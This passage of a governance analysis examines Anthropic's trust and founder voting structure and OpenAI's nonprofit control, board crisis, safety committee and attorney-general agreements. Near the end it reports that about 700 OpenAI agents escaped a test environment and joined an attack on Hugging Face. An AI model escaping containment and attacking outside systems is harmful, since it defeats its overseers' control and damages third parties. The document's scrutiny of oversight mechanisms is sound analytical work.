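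It would fit just as well if the employees' role were to block changes that the founders wanted. The employees could have both roles if an override needs the votes of both Class F and Class E, because they could then help the founders overrule the trust or protect it by refusing. Either way, Mowshowitz's wording implies that the founders cannot overrule the trust alone.

The cover of the prospectus gives no threshold for either class, so it is unclear from the cover what majority of the employees' votes an override needs, or whether four of the seven founders are enough to commit Founder LLC to one. The charter and the trust agreement govern those numbers. The 75% and 85% thresholds in the 2024 charter predate Class F and Class E and may no longer apply.

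If Anthropic had kept its old requirement for 85% of all voting stock and counted Class F towards it, the founders would have started with 50.1% and needed about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own, to reach the threshold. Outside investors could never have reached it without the founders. The same would be true of any override that counted the Class F share and required more than half of the votes.

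If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved the power to override the trust from a coalition of founders and investors to one of founders and staff. The trust would then be safer from a fund manager who wants faster growth, but it could still be overridden by the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

Employees would be a better safeguard than investors in one respect. Those with the most Class E votes have promised to give away the most stock, so they would personally lose less from a delay that lowered the share price, though their chosen charities would lose money. But employees also work for the founders. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board that dismissed him, and Anthropic's employees might likewise side with their managers against trustees whom most of them have never met.

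Class E expires with Class F, so an override that depended on both classes would end along with the founders' control, unless the documents provide a substitute. That would make the trust most secure after the founders had gone. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but sees it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

### "Controlled company" status

Stock exchanges normally require listed companies to have independent directors in certain roles. Nasdaq relaxes some of these rules for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power in director elections. According to UA.News, Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board, not because of the founders' 50.1%.

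Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and corporate governance committee, The Standard reports. Amodei is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. Without the exemption, every member of the committee would have to be independent. Anthropic says that most of its directors are independent, as are all the members of its audit and compensation committees.

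The exemption adds little to the founders' voting power, because Founder LLC can already decide who fills the three seats outside the trust's control. But it takes away a separate place where directors without management jobs could question the founders' preferred candidates. It is also odd that the legal basis for relaxing a rule meant to make management more accountable is an outside body set up for the same purpose.

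### The dispute over founder control

Anthropic told investors that its seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The company also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt investors financially, even in the long term. It acknowledged that the arrangement would make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder.

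The founders' votes limit the power that investors would gain from a stock market listing. The trust can protect a majority of the board, but it has no vote on general matters. With one vote per share and no Class F, large investment funds could have filled the other three seats, approved or rejected mergers and pressed for changes to the charter. A founder who gave away most of their stock would also have lost the votes attached to it. The new arrangement lets the founders keep their promises to charity without giving control of the company to whoever buys the shares.

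Critics who see a power grab can point out that the founders asked for votes they had never had just as the company was about to raise money from the public, and that buyers of Class A shares had no chance to bargain over the terms. Protos objects that public shareholders cannot vote the founders out, so they must simply trust that the founders are fit for the role. Popular AI accepts that the structure may protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but notes that it leaves decisions about Claude with a small group whose judgments may shape the product for years.

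The need to resist investors also does not explain why the founders should hold the extra votes. Anthropic could have given the 50.1% to the trust, whose members have no financial stake. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, the founders' roughly 10% stake would be worth about $150 billion. Even after giving away 80% of it, they would have about $30 billion between them. That gives them a strong personal interest in the company's growth, and the trust was meant to let people without such an interest make decisions about the company's leadership.

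A serious argument against giving the trust both powers is that it could then choose every director and approve any merger, while its five members pick their own successors. Dividing the votes gives the trust and the founders some ability to block each other. Whether this is a better safeguard depends largely on the override, because the founders' position is much stronger if they can also strip the trust of its powers with their employees' help.

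Anthropic says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, though the founders' part of it is less unusual. The Information compared it to Palantir, a data-analysis company, because Palantir also has a founder class of stock whose voting weight adjusts. Lichtenberg, citing the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic differs in that an outside trust elects most of the directors while the founders control the general vote. Seven founders also share the founder votes, whereas control of SpaceX is concentrated in Elon Musk.

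Ritter's figures give investors some reason to accept founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. But the companies that investors most want to own can most easily insist on unequal voting rights, so those rights may not have caused the higher returns.

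Outside shareholders sometimes push for caution rather than speed and profit. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, the company resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise child-safety policies at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. At Anthropic, shareholders who want more caution will also need the founders' votes to pass a proposal.

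## What the trustees have done and whether they could stop the company

The trustees' main power over what Anthropic builds and sells is their right to fill four of the seven seats on its board. They have appointed directors slowly since 2023. Nobody has reported that they have removed a director or publicly opposed a management decision.

### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served as voting trustees since Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023.

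| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Policy research | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | June 2025 | Still serving |
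| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | Still serving |

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, which leaves one seat empty. Lists from September 2026 that name only Shah, Bernanke and Fontaine as trustees are therefore out of date.

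The trust has not had five voting members since Matheny left to avoid conflicts with the policy work of his employer, RAND. Christiano then left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, which reduced the trust to three members, and it had only three for about 22 of the next 30 months. The trust has elected four directors, and Anthropic announced all of them while the trust had three members. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two trustees could have chosen each director.

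Cuéllar's departure raises a question about whether trustees are independent of the company. In August 2026, after little more than six months as a trustee, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Trustees are not allowed to hold a stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its managers. No evidence has emerged that this affected Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would remove much of the doubt.

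### Four directors and the empty seats

The trustees were months late in filling each of the first three seats.

| Seat | When the trust could fill it | Director | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023, as planned | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | When the board grew to seven seats | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 | Unclear |

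Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in Donald Trump's White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic published a statement in which Shah credited them with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. Financial Express reports that Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's appointees a majority. The trust must have elected Liddell too, since three of the other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

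The trustees became entitled to a board majority in November 2024 but took about 17 months to get one. They may have had good reasons for the delay, since few people are qualified to oversee a frontier developer, willing to do it and free of conflicts. But while a seat was empty, the directors chosen by founders and investors had a larger share of the votes than they would have had if it were filled.

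The majority was also short-lived. Financial Express lists six directors from the draft prospectus of October 2026, and Kreps is not among them. The trust's appointees were then Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, three of the six. The trust still had the right to elect a majority of the authorised seats, but its appointees were no longer a majority of the sitting directors.

### What influence the trustees are known to have had

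Anthropic announces the trust's appointments but does not publish its minutes or votes. The company's documents show which decisions the trustees hear about, and press reports give a little evidence of what they do with the information.

Besides choosing directors, the trustees give advice. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* reports that the company expects them to advise top management on critical decisions, including those about AI's risks. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Advice alone is a weak check, but managers have reason to listen to the trustees because they can replace most of the board.

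Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required the company to give the trustees information about new models. The policy sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies. Under the October 2024 edition, if the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decided that a model could go ahead without stronger safeguards, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trustees before proceeding. The trustees could then object, but the policy did not require their approval or set a minimum number of days for them to read the evidence.

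Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and press reports in 2026 credited the trustees with encouraging it to do so. These reports are the best evidence that the trustees have affected a decision about a particular model, but they aren't a published record of the trustees' advice. Even if the reports are right, they don't show what would have happened if management had disagreed.

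Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder case for the trust's defenders. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company defends this kind of change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer leaves the field to less careful ones. Critics answer that a promise to stop has little value if it lapses whenever stopping would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

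The trust did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its best-known safety commitment. Under the earlier policy, the board had to consult the trustees before approving changes, but the trustees had no vote, and their appointees held at most half of the board seats at the time. It is unclear what the trustees advised. They may have agreed with the change, in which case the trust did not fail, but people who expected it to defend the commitment misjudged it. Or they may have objected and either lost the argument or chosen not to use their power over directors.

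### If the founders want to release a model and the trustees object

Suppose Anthropic's management plans to release a new model in three weeks, and all seven founders support the plan. The trustees read the test results and conclude that the model needs three more months of work. The board has the six members listed in the draft prospectus, and one of the trust's seats is empty.

The trustees would first ask management to wait. If management refused, they could take their concerns to the board's safety and risk committee, whose members, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, are Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both. They could press for a board meeting within days, but a motion to delay the release would fail on a 3–3 vote. Dario Amodei might also be able to break the tie.

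The trustees would therefore need to fill their empty seat. Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent instead of at a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The trust is the only holder of its class of stock, so it might elect a director in a day. Finding a candidate could take far longer, as the 15-month delay over Liddell's seat suggests, so trustees who expected to need a fourth vote would be wise to have one ready.

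| Step | Time needed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask management to wait | Days | Management |
| Elect a fourth director | One day on paper, possibly months in practice | Nobody, if a suitable person will serve |
| Vote to delay the release | Days, to call a meeting | Any one of the trust's four directors, by siding with the other three |
| Replace a director who sides with management | One day on paper, possibly months in practice | Nobody, if a suitable person will serve |
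| Dismiss a chief executive who ignores the vote | The same meeting or another | Any one of the trust's four directors, by siding with the other three |

If four directors agreed with the trustees, the trustees would win. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote would not help the founders, because it does not cover product releases or the trust's directors. They would have to persuade one of those directors or try to override the trust with the employees' help. If the override required a stockholder meeting, it would take weeks, and the board could delay the launch in the meantime.

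The founders could make a serious argument to the directors against delay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A director chosen by the trust might fear that a three-month delay would make the company lose its lead, along with the influence the trust wants it to use well. That director would have to explain the decision to the trustees but would not have to obey them. If the trustees kept removing directors until one agreed with them, they would also find it harder to recruit replacements.

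If the board could not act within three weeks, the release would go ahead. The trustees could still try to reverse it, since Anthropic can cut off access to models running on computers it controls. NDTV Profit reports that the company temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 during a dispute with the Trump administration. Withdrawal would prevent further use through Anthropic's own service, but it would not undo a cyberattack or recover a stolen copy.

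### If investors want to remove the trust

Suppose the delay happens, the share price falls by a third, and several large funds decide to try to abolish the trust. They could buy shares and campaign, but Anthropic warns in its filing, as Lichtenberg reports, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. The funds also could not force a charter amendment, since the board, the founders and the trust could each block it.

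The funds' realistic hope would be an override, which would need the support of the founders and perhaps the employees. A fall in the share price might help win over both groups, since they own a great deal of stock. The funds could start lobbying the next day, but an override might take weeks or months, depending on what the charter and trust agreement require. The founders could end the campaign at once by refusing to support it.

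The funds might also gain nothing. If the trust lost its seats while the founders' special share existed, and the charter made no other provision for those seats, the founders could use that share to elect the whole board. Investors would have replaced an outside body that must consider their interests with seven insiders who had even more power.

Investors also cannot expect the founders' charitable gifts to weaken that control. Lichtenberg writes that each founder keeps a say over the special share even after giving away 98% of their stock.

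Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. According to KSL, even if someone not bound by the company's mission acquired the trust's stock, directors would have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". If investors removed the trust, Anthropic would therefore still be a public benefit corporation, though the people choosing its directors might care less about public benefit.

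### If the trustees themselves act badly

If one trustee took a bribe or stopped attending meetings, the other trustees could decline to re-elect that person when the one-year term ended, and the company could not block the decision.

A corrupt majority is harder to deal with. If three of the four serving trustees secretly agreed to help a competitor, they could replace the trust's directors with allies, who could then dismiss Dario Amodei and cancel a profitable product. The trustees' annual terms would not protect the company, because the three could re-elect one another without its consent.

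The new directors would still owe loyalty to Anthropic and its stockholders. A stockholder could sue them, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear an urgent request for an injunction within weeks. The stockholder would need evidence of disloyalty, since the court would normally respect an honest decision to cancel the product.

The company could also sue the trustees, as could stockholders who have held a large stake for long enough. But the board normally decides whether a company sues, and in this example the trustees have just chosen most of its members, so a long-standing investor would be a more likely plaintiff. The funds that bought shares at the listing might not have held them long enough to sue. A full case could take a year or more.

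The override would probably be the quickest remedy because founders and employees could use it on suspicion alone, without the proof of wrongdoing that a court would require.

Trustees are more likely to neglect their duties than to take bribes, and the trust's long vacancies give some reason to worry about neglect. The people with the power to complain often have little reason to. An empty seat leaves the founders with more influence, and investors who want rapid growth may be happy with trustees who rarely ask questions.

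### Who can sue over the public purpose

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the company's stated purpose. A member of the public injured by a product could still bring an ordinary claim for damages, but that claim would concern the injury, not the directors' duty to balance the company's purpose against stockholders' financial interests.

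Before the listing, plaintiffs needed 2% of Anthropic's shares to sue. That was about $19 billion worth at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion that Kahn reports, so only the largest investors could realistically have sued. The listing cut the requirement to $2 million worth. The statute lets stockholders combine their holdings, so 1,000 people with $2,000 each could qualify, and a charity or pension fund could qualify alone.

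The change did not help the trust, because its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the outstanding stock and has no economic rights. Under the statute's wording, the trustees probably could not bring such a suit unless other stockholders joined them, so they would have to replace the directors instead.

Plaintiffs who meet the threshold and sue on the company's behalf must usually also have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. They must ask the board to act first or show why it could not judge the matter fairly, and then overcome the statute's generous protection for directors' judgment. Directors without a conflict will rarely have to pay damages, because Delaware law does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Plaintiffs could more realistically seek a court order to stop or reconsider a decision.

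If the board approved a release without reading a report that the model could help design a biological weapon, stockholders might have a case because the directors did not inform themselves. The case would be much weaker if the directors had read the report, questioned the scientists and approved the release anyway. The prospect of a suit may therefore make the board more thorough without making it more cautious. Stockholders would also struggle to win a suit against the board for being too cautious. Anthropic has already warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit.

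### Objections to relying on the trust

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, of AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might be powerless because a few investors might have been able to overrule it under terms that Anthropic had not published. Part of this objection has weakened because he later accepted the charter's thresholds and the trust agreement is now public. It is still doubtful whether the trustees would ever use their power against management. Fear of that power can influence managers even if the trustees never use it, but nobody outside the company can tell how much Anthropic's managers fear it.

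A more practical problem is that the trustees depend on the company for information. Shah and Fontaine run other organisations, and Stubbs is a professor at Harvard. They cannot test a frontier model themselves, and the company's managers decide much of what they see. The trustees have a right to request information, and two of their appointees sit on the safety and risk committee. But without a source such as independent testers inside the company who report directly to them, the trustees may not know what to ask until after a launch.

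Some critics object that the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's managers take part in the search, and its president has praised each of the three trustees who joined in 2026. This process may eventually fill the trust with people management finds agreeable. One reply is that investors would choose trustees who favoured profit, and a government might choose its political allies. A well-known trustee such as Bernanke also has a reputation to protect and does not need Anthropic's approval. But independence of mind is hard to judge from a biography, and the public cannot reject an appointment.

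The trust's membership supports Mowshowitz's view that it is not an AI safety body. Christiano, the only trustee to have made his career in technical AI safety research, left in April 2024. The current four are experts in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Anthropic has always described the trust as covering more than safety research, and problems such as mass unemployment or military use require other kinds of knowledge. Trustees can also consult specialists. Even so, a dispute over whether a model is deceiving its testers would depend on technical evidence, and it would help to have at least one trustee who could challenge the company's interpretation of it. The trustees could appoint such a person to the empty seat.

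Finally, employees might leave if the trustees acted. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's employees could do the same, and they would take their knowledge of how to build its models to competitors that might be less careful. The danger would be greatest if the trustees' directors dismissed Dario Amodei suddenly and gave no clear reason. Staff would accept a three-month delay with published evidence much more easily, especially those who joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety, some of whom might resign if the trustees did nothing.

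## OpenAI's controlling nonprofit and the state attorneys general

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015. OpenAI added a for-profit business in 2019. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, and most of them lost their seats within a week. OpenAI turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, now have written commitments about how the nonprofit will control the company.

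### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors appoint their own successors and owe their duties to its mission. It also has no shares to sell, and donations fell far short of what OpenAI wanted to spend on computing. Musk, its best-known early donor, gave $38 million.

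In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Any money left after everyone reached their caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board ran the company through a subsidiary. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. It got no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

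### The five days in November 2023

The board then had six members, any four of whom could dismiss the chief executive. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

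On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and several senior researchers left too.

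By Saturday, Microsoft and venture investors were pressing the board to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Employees therefore had no serious accusation to weigh against losing their chief executive.

Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft and that their colleagues could join them.

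On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

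### Why the board's powers were not enough

The board's formal position was very strong. It could dismiss the chief executive, no stockholder could vote it out, and its duty was to the mission rather than to investors. No court reversed its decision. The directors gave way because they risked being left in legal control of a company with almost no staff. They could not make employees work for OpenAI, and Microsoft was offering those employees jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work without the nonprofit.

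Some critics blame the structure and argue that better directors would have lost as well. The nonprofit had little money of its own, and the business it controlled depended on one large investor that could hire away all the staff. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

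Others blame the directors for how they fired Altman. They warned nobody, had no permanent successor ready and never published their evidence. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the board that commissioned it owed its seats to the settlement. Toner defended the secrecy in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and that the directors expected him to undermine them if he learned of their plan.

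Employees also had money at stake. They held interests in the for-profit company and were about to sell some of them to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk. It is hard to tell how much the money mattered, because staff who cared only about the work had reason to fear the company's collapse too, and signing became easier as more colleagues did.

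These explanations are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. The structure allowed staff and Microsoft to resist the board, and many of them had a financial motive to do so. But the board might have kept enough employees on its side to survive the weekend if it had published detailed evidence on the Friday. Because the board published almost nothing, the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a release over a specific, documented danger.

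### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control of it. The nonprofit would have held shares and concentrated on philanthropy, with no stated role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. OpenAI said it had to raise more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional equity. In addition, the $6.6 billion it had raised in October 2024 would become debt if it did not restructure within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

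OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to approve the plan, or at least not oppose it. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California was conducting his own. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025. Taylor, by then the board's chair, said that after discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general, the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still said the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

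Law professors told Engadget that a promise of nonprofit control meant little without details. Jill Horwitz of Northwestern University asked who would choose the directors and whether investors would have a say. Michael Dorff of UCLA said a special class of stock with the right to elect directors would be more stable than a majority of ordinary shares. OpenAI adopted a version of that design.

### What the nonprofit kept

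The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The October terms valued the company at roughly $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

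In return the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Whether that was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let V be the company's eventual value and C the total that investors could have received under the caps. Ignoring the warrant and any smaller claims the nonprofit had, it would have received V − C under the old terms, and gets 0.26V under the new ones. The old terms were better for the nonprofit only if

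V − C > 0.26V, so V > C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $200 billion under the old terms and $312 billion under the new ones. At $3 trillion, it would have had $2 trillion under the old terms and $780 billion under the new ones. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the scenario its mission is about, where AGI makes OpenAI enormously valuable. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on similar grounds that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

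The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Class N gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that right "sole", so other stockholders may have some power to remove them too. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

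The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- merge, change hands or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create new stock that can vote for directors, with an exception for one existing class
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms Class N, including through a merger

The last of these stops the company from using a merger to abolish the special stock.

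### The safety committee

The Foundation's most direct power over AI models is through its Safety and Security Committee. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

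The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. Anthropic's directors must balance the two. If a three-month safety delay would cost OpenAI $10 billion, its directors cannot count that cost as a reason against the delay. They could still bring in some commercial reasoning by arguing that a richer OpenAI would make AI safer.

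The rule also depends on what counts as a safety question. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the charter does not define the phrase. Most decisions about a new model involve both safety and revenue, so whoever classifies a decision has considerable influence over it.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, Altman or someone he designates normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee has to intervene to change that decision. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had objected. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because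 the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI gave anything up by delaying them.

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's disclosures about the weeks before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was not necessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded a halt if it had known.

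The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Like Anthropic's trustees, they therefore depend mainly on the company's managers for information. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

### What the attorneys general can enforce

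Members of the public normally cannot sue a nonprofit for straying from its mission, so state law leaves enforcement to an attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Attorney General Jennings as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, wherever they were incorporated, but no attorney general has such a role over Anthropic's trust.

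Both officials agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for commitments, most of which appear in both states' documents. They include the powers of the Foundation and its committee, as well as these duties:

| Subject | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| Separate directors | Within a year, have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board |
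| Independent directors | Fill most of the company's board with people who are not managers and have no compromising interests, in the board's own judgment |
| Public reports | Publish an account of progress toward the mission at least once a year |
| Meetings | Make Foundation directors available to California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter |
| Resources | Give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge |
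| Training | Train directors who sit on both boards in their duties to the mission |
| Headquarters | Keep both headquarters in California, subject to the directors' legal duties |

California also gets at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in Class N's rights or a move out of the state. The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. California's attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

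The memorandum gives neither attorney general a veto over such a change. But three weeks is long enough to ask a court for an injunction, and OpenAI has agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court will hear disputes under the California agreement. OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Bonta also based his decision on the information OpenAI gave him and reserved all his rights, so he could act if OpenAI turned out to have withheld something material. Unwinding the restructuring would be much harder once the public owned shares.

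The attorneys general have much less say over particular AI models. They cannot appoint a director, order a safety test or approve a release. An attorney general who thought a model was dangerous would probably have to argue that the Foundation had failed to stop it, because the Foundation signed the memorandum and its directors owe duties to the mission. That is difficult to argue in the few weeks before a launch. The memorandum also sets no fines for violations.

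Even so, the two attorneys general have already changed more at OpenAI than its dismissed directors did. They helped keep the nonprofit in control when the company wanted to end that arrangement, and they can question its executives under an agreement that OpenAI cannot cancel. Bonta's office has also confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy. Both attorneys general are elected, so they have a democratic mandate that no trustee has, but their successors may be less interested in OpenAI or more interested in keeping its jobs in the state.

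### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission himself by suing Altman, Brockman and the company. He alleged that they had "stolen a charity" and that Microsoft had helped them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

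On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. California allows three years to bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had realised what was happening only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about the plans for a for-profit company since 2017 and had pushed for one himself.

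Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had created great value for the nonprofit. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the date Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact. The ruling does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case and remain best placed to bring a similar claim.

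### The planned stock market listing

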